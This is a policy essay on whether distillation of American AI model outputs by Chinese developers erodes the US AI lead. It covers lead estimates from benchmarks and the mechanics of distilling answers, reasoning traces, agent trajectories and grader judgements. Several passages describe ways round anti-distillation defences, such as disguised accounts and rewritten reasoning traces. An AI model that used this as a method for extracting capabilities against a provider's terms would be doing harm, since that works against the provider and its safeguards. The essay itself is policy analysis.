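# Whether capability leakage through AI model outputs undermines strategies built on a Western AI lead

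## What a national AI lead is for, and how model outputs give part of it away

An AI lead is how far one country's developers are ahead of another's. People usually judge it by comparing what each side's best models can do, and express it in months. The United States has a lead over China, and several strategies for dealing with advanced AI depend on keeping it. Some advocates of these strategies want to use the lead time to make the technology safe, some want to bargain with the lead, and some want to win outright. All of these strategies are harder to carry out because American AI companies make money by selling their models' outputs, which a rival can collect and use to train its own models.

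ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China's best models six to seven months behind America's. It also gives the top American laboratories roughly 16 times as much compute (the processing power used to train and run models) as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on the past relation between compute and capability, the think tank IFP estimated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. By IFP's estimate, which ChinaTalk relays, Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models.

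In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, a US official says the government sees industrial-scale copying of outputs as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations say copying is one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says America has five times China's compute but leads by only three to six months. It attributes this not to copying but to the fact that many AI companies, and many uses other than AI, share each country's chips. A national total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute any one laboratory can use for a model. This is a fair objection to the five-to-one figure, but a weaker one to the 16-to-one figure, which compares the leading laboratories directly.

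### Selling answers, and training on them

A leading American developer seldom releases the weights of its best model. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the model, and they stay on the developer's servers or on those of a cloud company that runs the model for it. The head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, who once sat on OpenAI's board, puts the file at several terabytes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), which makes theft awkward but possible. Customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a query, the model processes it on the provider's chips, and the customer gets back an output such as a paragraph, a proof or a working program. When the model does a longer coding job, the customer also sees the actions it takes, such as the files it edits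 and the tests it runs.

Output leakage occurs when a rival uses a deployed model's outputs to acquire some of the model's capabilities. The rival needs only an account, whereas stealing the model's weights requires getting into the servers.

Distillation transfers capability by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It has legitimate uses. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones, as Toner told the senators, and academics routinely distil other people's models. US officials and companies call it adversarial distillation when someone distils a provider's model against the provider's terms, usually through disguised accounts.

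The work goes in three steps:

1. Query. The developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, chosen to draw out the skill it wants.
2. Filter. It throws away answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written. For code this is cheap, since the developer can run each program and see whether it works.
3. Train. It adjusts the student on the questions and the surviving answers until the student tends to answer such questions in the same way.

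Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small and fairly open example in November 2024. According to The Straits Times, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had the cheaper GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a little further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach is attractive to a team short of chips because the team can keep the answer to an expensive query and reuse it.

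American developers at the frontier have no better model to imitate, so they rely more and more on reinforcement learning, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. In this method, a model tries a hard problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The article says these developers now spend over half their compute on such methods. A distiller also saves money here, because it gets the successful attempts without paying for the failed ones. The article cites DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Since DeepSeek owned both models, the result shows how well the technique works but doesn't measure what anyone has taken from American companies.

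Developers can use a model's outputs for more than imitating it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank that wants tougher countermeasures, describes developers using a stronger American model to clean their training data and to grade their own model's attempts at difficult tasks. This work runs on American hardware, which frees the developers' own scarce chips for other uses. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model, most easily when it is open-weight, meaning the developer has published the parameters for anyone to run or alter.

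Distillation cannot deliver a whole model. Toner describes it as a way to speed up or skip certain phases of training inside a pipeline that the follower still has to build, and she doubts that it is the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. It is one part of what people in the field call fast-following, which means using every available route to benefit from the leader's work. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. A company that trails by a few months can buy training data from a few months ago at a fraction of the original price, read about methods that others have already shown to work, hire people who know those methods, or rent and smuggle American chips, and some rivals steal outright.

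American providers cannot completely prevent leakage through model outputs and stay in business. A distiller's query can look just like a customer's, so stricter screening also turns away legitimate users. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, may lose 5–7% of its revenue because of its latest measures, according to the Hindustan Times.

### The argument for holding a lead

Lead-based strategies differ a good deal in temper, but the same four premises sit underneath them:

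1. A lead exists.
2. The leader can keep it for as long as the strategy needs.
3. Holding it allows some action, X.
4. X is better than anything the leader could do without a lead.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the argument in full, though Anthropic has a stake in it because it sells the models that Chinese firms distil. The paper puts American systems at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. If Washington disrupts distillation and tightens its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools sold to China, Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It hopes this lead would let democracies write the rules for AI, get favourable terms from authoritarian states, and talk to Chinese experts about safety from a position of strength. Without such a lead, it fears a neck-and-neck race in which companies skip precautions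 to release sooner and governments put off regulation to avoid falling behind.

Leakage doesn't weaken the first premise, because any measurement of today's gap already includes whatever Chinese developers have learned from American outputs. A measured lead of six months is what remains after leakage. Leakage does weaken the second premise. If an American company spends heavily and releases a much better model, it advances the frontier but also gives every follower better outputs to learn from. According to CNAS, when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A leader in this position can keep improving its models while its lead grows much less than its spending.

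The third premise fails along with the second whenever X takes longer than the lead lasts. If X takes eighteen months of unhurried work and the follower catches up after six, the leader never finishes X, even if its lead was real at the start. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, states this limit: if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

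That reasoning assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows, and much of the debate depends on this assumption. A follower that learns from the leader's outputs may slow down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore want analysts to ask what the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. Within the American part, they single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is comparatively fixable. In ChinaTalk's rough example, drafting gives China six months, and American laboratories hold their new models back for an extra six. Chinese laboratories then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. China's dependence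 on American models could therefore help the lead last longer in a slowdown, even though it normally shortens the lead.

Critics can challenge the fourth premise without appealing to leakage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants for America. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

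### What each use of a lead requires

On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. She asked how far ahead was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded that in practice it was "the larger, the better". That is a poor basis for judging the second premise, because "as long as the strategy needs" means nothing until somebody names the strategy.

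The kind of lead also matters. A capability lead means better models, a compute lead means more chips for training and running them, and a deployment lead means more actual use, at home or among customers abroad. A country can lead in one of these without leading in the others. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains China's competitive models by observing that export controls constrain a whole ecosystem more than they constrain any single training run, so a country short of chips can still produce an impressive model. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that Chinese models can reshape the market without beating the American ones, provided they are useful, available and widely adopted. Anthropic agrees that fast adoption could make up for weaker models. Qian thinks such considerations confuse the debate about slowing down, because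 Americans keep citing Chinese strengths in electricity, data or adoption as though they were strengths at the frontier.

Four uses of a lead come up often. The most discussed is time for alignment work, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could, if developers used it well, greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes export controls in the same plan, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) lists action against unauthorised distillation among the measures he backs.

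Bargaining by a coalition is often called the entente strategy. A group of democracies gains a lead, uses it to deter rivals, and offers them a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. A strategy of dominance makes no such offer. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Anthropic offers something like a mechanism, arguing that a military can field a new AI capability within weeks and that better AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which widens the lead further. Bauschard says the step from a marginal advantage on a frontier model to military domination is unexplained, and he has a point if the lead is only a matter of months.

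The remaining, more modest use of a lead is to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself. Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. How long such a head start lasts depends on the follower's skill in that field. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that a joint US and British government assessment put Kimi K3, which he considers probably the most capable Chinese model, closer to six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

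| Use of the lead | Kind of lead it needs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Time for alignment work | Capability, backed by enough compute that a slowed leader stays in front | The length of the slowdown; Amodei speaks of a year or two |
| Bargaining by a coalition | Capability and deployment, to have something to offer, and compute to withhold | Through the talks and for as long as rivals need a reason to comply; Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months |
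| Dominance | Capability, compute and deployment together, by a wide margin | Until rivals can no longer catch up, perhaps indefinitely |
| Head start for defenders | Capability in the relevant skill, and deployment to the people who make the repairs | Weeks or months after each new model |

### Shorter, impossible to keep, or worthless

People who say that leakage "undermines" the American lead may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

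The mildest claim is that leakage shortens the lead. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates in the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. CNAS explains that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that no outside analyst has the model, the data or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed.

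The claim that leakage makes the lead impossible to keep goes much further, and so far the record is against it, since the gap has survived years of distillation. Some Chinese executives doubt that copying can ever close it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, barred his company's AI division from distilling outside models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his reasons, which was that distillation lets a follower keep narrowing the gap but truly surpassing the leader remains difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap could instead widen to nine months as American companies guard their outputs and Washington restricts chip rentals in Asia. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, does think that chip restrictions buy only "a handful of years", but that is because it expects China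 to eventually make its own advanced chips, which could end a lead even if nothing leaked.

If a follower stays six months behind for a decade, the leader has kept its lead in one sense. Defenders get six months with every new model before the follower catches up to it. But the leader can't combine those half-years into a single five-year pause.

The strongest claim is that leakage makes the lead worthless, and it does not follow from either of the other two. It would be true only if every use of a lead needed more time than the remaining gap allows, and if leads in compute and deployment were also worthless. A six-month gap leaves enough time for a month of concentrated bug-fixing, but not for a two-year slowdown unless the follower slows as well.

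People use the same half-year lead to support nearly opposite advice. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, says the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him but argues that China could not keep up as it does without American help, so the fear that it would overtake a slower America should be reconsidered. Sacks's argument assumes that if America slowed down, Chinese developers would continue at full speed with fewer new American models to learn from, which is harder to believe the more one thinks leakage helps them.

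## How far ahead the leading American models are

Estimates of the American lead range from three to nine months, but the people who made them may not disagree about the models. Each estimate depends on which skills the tests cover, which models you compare, and whether you count backwards or forwards in time. People who quote a figure often don't specify these choices.

### Counting backwards and counting forwards

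The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 notes that people usually mean the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one is a forecast and depends on assumptions about chips, talent and much else.

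Suppose both sides improve steadily, and the leader is d points ahead on some scale of capability. Then:

- backward-looking gap = d ÷ the leader's past speed
- forward-looking gap = d ÷ the follower's future speed

If the leader is 5 points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year, the backward-looking gap is a little over four months. A follower that also gains 14 points a year will need the same four months to reach the leader's current level, but a follower that gains only 10 will need six. Anything that slows the follower, such as losing access to American outputs or chips, therefore lengthens the forward-looking gap immediately. The backward-looking gap grows only later, when the follower's next models are weaker than they would have been.

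If an American company released a far better model tomorrow, the gap in capability would grow much wider, but the gap in time would not change, because the date on which American models first reached China's present level would stay the same.

### From test scores to months

Many estimates of the general gap rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The method, item response theory, gives each model one capability number, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s:

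expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all these numbers together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. This lets it compare two models even if nobody has run them on the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

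To convert a gap in points into months, you need to know how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI finds that they have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gap would amount to ten months instead of four. So the gap in months may shrink because American models are improving faster, and China may be no closer in capability.

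Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September, they score 162.5 and 157.3, about 5 points apart. That gap equals 4.4 months of progress at 14 points a year, or 4.1 months at 15 points a year, the rate in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

The lead is similar when measured by release dates. The first American model to score above Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and came out on 5 March, 4.4 months before Kimi K3. The previous American record holder, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2 and came out 5.3 months before Kimi K3. The American frontier passed Kimi K3's level between those two releases. Epoch's fitted trend line, which smooths out the jumps, crosses that level around 10 February, five months before Kimi K3 came out.

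These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models passed the bottom of that range seven months before Kimi K3's release and the top less than three months before it. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. In an earlier edition, which Epoch used to study open-weight models, GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 157.7, and the first American models to score above 158 came out on 23 April. A Chinese model that scored 158 in mid-July would have been 12 weeks behind under that edition and 19 weeks behind under the September edition.

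For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 chose Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, as the target and estimated its ECI at 161. If Chinese progress stays on trend, the best Chinese model should reach that score around 7 March 2027. Moonshot, on its own trend, should reach it by 23 December 2026. The post reports gaps of 11 and 8.6 months because it counts from Mythos Preview's release. Counting from Kimi K3's release fits the definition better and gives gaps of just under eight months for China and just over five for Moonshot. Both forecast dates are probably a little too late, because they used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points below Epoch's later one.

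### What the longer record shows

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that time, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The average includes the slow early period, and it leaves out Kimi K3 because the data end in December 2025.

Judging by its minimum, Epoch seems to measure how long China took to match each American model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, beat OpenAI's o1-mini four months after o1-mini came out. But the first American model stronger than R1 was OpenAI's o1, released only one month before R1, so measuring from o1 would give a gap well below Epoch's minimum.

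The same catch-up count, worked out from Epoch's September table, gives these results for every American record since GPT-5:

| American record | Release date | ECI | First Chinese model above it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
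| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September | More than 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | None by 1 September | More than 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | None by 1 September | More than 2.8 |

Some of the Chinese models scored higher by less than a point, which is well within the margin of error. Even so, the five completed catch-ups took an average of six and a half months, close to Epoch's longer-run figure. These times show how long each American lead lasted before a Chinese model caught up, so they are more informative for anyone planning to use a lead than the four or five months that separated Kimi K3 from its nearest American equivalents.

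Epoch separately found a smaller gap for open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. This is a different comparison, because some open-weight models are American and some strong Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are available only through an API. The two figures also don't match. At 14 to 15 points a year, gaining 8 points should take between six and seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Uneven releases may explain the mismatch, as they do for DeepSeek-R1, but the mismatch is a reason to treat four months as a low estimate.

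### Hacking skills

Governments have tested cyber capabilities more closely than most others, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous no matter who uses it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

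The length of the task accounts for much of that four-to-seven-month range. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched an American model about four months older on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on that test. The institute gives this result less weight because it comes from few scenarios, and because a model might fail because it lacks long-range planning rather than hacking skill.

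A month after GLM-5.2, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

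The text of this assessment doesn't include the six-month figure that Chris McGuire drew from it, and says only that Kimi K3 is "significantly below" the leading models. The testers plotted Kimi K3 against the American trend over time, which allows a rough estimate of the gap in months, but Kimi K3's overall score is based only on the Chrome test and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. McGuire, who argues for tighter controls on China, told CFR that China is six to eight months behind overall.

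Two more cyber estimates are close to his six months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index built for cyber skills. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware reported this as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Barry measured only cyber skills. The security research firm Lyptus Research puts open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

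### Why the usual figures probably understate the lead

All these comparisons date a model from its release, but its developer has it earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Anthropic's employees could use some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though scaling01 isn't sure which. The first public model to score above 161 came out on 23 April, so Anthropic may have had that level of capability two months before anyone could buy it. Chinese companies presumably hold models back too, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays adds to the lead. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month. This extra time matters to a company that uses its unreleased models, but it doesn't help customers.

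Benchmarks can also make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is. When a test's questions are public, developers can train on similar ones, whether or not they mean to cheat. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compares public tests with tests whose questions stay secret. Chinese models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the secret ones. American companies train for benchmarks too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says it is standard practice at many laboratories to buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. If Ihle is right, though, this practice has helped Chinese scores more.

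The ECI reduces the influence of any one test, but it can't correct for models that generally do better on public tests than in ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 may outscore it on the benchmarks they chose.

They also argue that each generation of open models takes half as long as the last to catch up. Their latest example is Kimi K2.6, which passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, against 8.5 months for the equivalent step in the previous generation. The halving depends on which model they start from. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, catch-up time still fell, but by less than half.

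Chinese models perform best in coding and in agentic work, where a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. On the Intelligence Index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, which gives such tasks most of the weight, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. The American lead also varies within coding. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 81 points and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85 on tasks in a computer terminal, but on long programming projects GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.

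Outside coding, the difference can be much larger. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on tax work and counts an attempt as a success only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, GLM-5.3 0.4% and Kimi K3 never. Surge sells training data and has an interest in showing that models still need it. Such a strict pass mark also turns modest differences in quality into large differences in score. Several American models did poorly too, including GPT-6 Astra, which passed 4.8% of the time. Still, a company would see a wider American lead in tax work than in building websites.

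### The gap since the summer

Artificial Analysis' more recent scores seem to show China falling far behind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on its index, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each scored 60. By November the gap had grown from 3 points to 18, with the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware.

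Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than its predecessor had in August, and Moonshot is unlikely to have released a successor that much worse. The new index includes tests on which Chinese models do less well, such as one of how often a model makes things up. American companies have also released stronger models since August, so some of the widening is probably real. Measuring how much would require scoring the August and November models with the same method. Even then, the points wouldn't convert into months at a fixed rate, because the index stops at 100 and gains become harder near the top.

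The timing of releases makes it harder still to tell whether the gap is growing. The measured gap is smallest on the day a follower releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro when it came out. By 1 September no Chinese model on Epoch's list had beaten Kimi K3, so the measured gap had grown to 5.9 months. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Such delays widen the measured gap even if no weaker model has been released.

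For general capability, six or seven months is a better working estimate of the American lead than four. Chinese developers have taken roughly that long to beat recent American records, and secret tests and unreleased models suggest that the true figure is higher. This estimate covers the period up to the summer of 2026. Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's September table, and the changed Artificial Analysis index can't show how many months apart they are.

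## Which parts of a lead leak through outputs and which do not

An American lead of six or seven months rests on models with particular skills, the methods and practice tasks that produced those skills, the chips, the customers who fund the work, and the people who know how to repeat it. A rival that trains on a model's outputs can learn only from what those outputs contain. It can copy how a model lays out a proof much more easily than it can recover what the developer learned from failed experiments about how to train such a model.

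### Answers and style

In early 2023 many people thought that open models would soon match ChatGPT, because developers were training them on ChatGPT's answers and reporting results close to the original's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own copies. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of imitation data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good or better.

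Results differed on tests with right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest model scored 20% before this training and 15% after it. The training had mainly changed the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original open model also used a list 13% of the time, the copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The copies also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, so raters who didn't check the facts missed the errors.

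Copying a single skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the same model's score from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%, so a small, cheap dataset closed most of the gap. The researchers concluded that copying one skill is feasible, but copying a whole model would take a far larger and more varied dataset than anyone had. They thought open developers would gain more from improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

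### Reasoning traces

By 2025 developers could copy reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out. These are better training material than answers alone because they also show a student model how to reach the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made 800,000 examples to teach smaller models. For about 600,000 of them, it gave problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic to a partly trained version of R1, sampled several attempts at each, and discarded the wrong or unreadable ones. The rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 study.

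DeepSeek trained six open models on these examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 9.3%. On graduate-level science questions, though, GPT-4o scored 49.9% and the smallest DeepSeek model scored 33.8%.

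This success is consistent with the findings of Gudibande and colleagues, because DeepSeek met most of the conditions under which they expected imitation to work. It concentrated on a family of related skills, kept only correct solutions to the reasoning problems, and started from stronger base models.

A student model can learn much less from a teacher's final answers than from its full reasoning traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares small models trained on each. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% after training on traces and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On harder mathematics problems, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%. The low scores from answers alone suggest that the students learned to give a number without working it out, so a more careful distiller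 might lose less. The gap is also likely to be unusually large in mathematics, where the final answer may be a single number, because other outputs, such as a finished computer program, contain much more of the solution.

Providers now mostly hide their models' reasoning traces, but a rival can generate substitutes. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

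*TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer but writes a new reasoning trace in the style of the student's own model family, instead of trying to recover the teacher's reasoning. The theory is that a student may learn more from reasoning that resembles its own. A second model scores how authentic each trace looks, and the system keeps the best of four. The paper's comparisons don't separate the effect of style from every other difference between the training pipelines, so the theory is unproven. If it is right, hiding the original trace protects less than one might expect, because a student could learn more from a rewritten trace than from the original.

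### Why a solution is cheaper to copy than to find

Suppose that, during reinforcement learning, a model solves a certain kind of problem once in every 100 attempts. Its developer then pays for about 100 attempts, and for checking them, to get one success:

- cost of finding a solution = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success
- cost of copying a solution = price of a good answer + cost of training on it

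Attempts at harder problems succeed less often, so searching for solutions gets more expensive. The cost of copying rises much less, because the trained model solves such problems fairly reliably by the time it is on sale, and a customer seldom has to pay for dozens of failures.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek reports that the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems before every adjustment to its parameters. Over 10,400 adjustments, that comes to 5.3 million attempts, each of which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The training took a reported 101,000 hours of chip time. Producing the datasets of worked examples took only 5,000 hours, because by then DeepSeek had a model that could solve the problems.

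DeepSeek also compared the two routes directly, using Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on the 800,000 examples from R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
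| 32B model after distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation did better on every test, but the result is a poor guide for a large laboratory. DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model reached 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning without a teacher, which is higher than the distilled 32B model's score. Small models gain more from copying because they are worse at finding solutions on their own. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

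Copying also misses some of what the search teaches. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The model therefore learns from its failures, most of which a distiller never sees.

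### Actions on a computer

Even if a provider hides a model's reasoning, customers can still see the actions the model takes on their computers. ChinaTalk points out that most coding tools run on the customer's machine, so the model has to send its instructions there. The customer gets an agentic trajectory, a record of what the model did and what happened next. A distiller can then test the finished programs and keep only the trajectories that produced working ones.

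*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measures how much a student learns from actions alone when the tasks are on websites. A student trained on complete trajectories, including the teacher's reasoning, completed 41.5% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark. A student trained without the reasoning completed 33.6%. This loss is much smaller than in the arithmetic experiment, though some of the remaining score may reflect what the student could already do.

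Training the student on partial reasoning was worse than training it on none. When the researchers cut the teacher's blocks of reasoning from an average of about 1,000 characters to 500, the student's success rate fell to 31.0%, and at 250 it fell to 26.8%. A teacher with a larger thinking budget produced an even weaker student, at 24.4%. The researchers suspect that this teacher did more of its reasoning internally and wrote down only a summary. A provider that shows customers a summary may therefore make the trace less useful as training data, but a distiller can delete the summary and train on the actions.

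### A stronger model's judgements

Distillers can use a stronger model as a grader and turn its grades into rewards for their own model. CNAS notes that a weak model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a highly capable one can judge whether a program translated into another programming language still works in every respect.

DeepSeek used its own V3 to judge answers, and a rival could use an American model instead. For some questions with known answers, V3 compared each attempt with the correct answer. To teach helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It then used 66,000 pairs to train a separate model that scores new answers.

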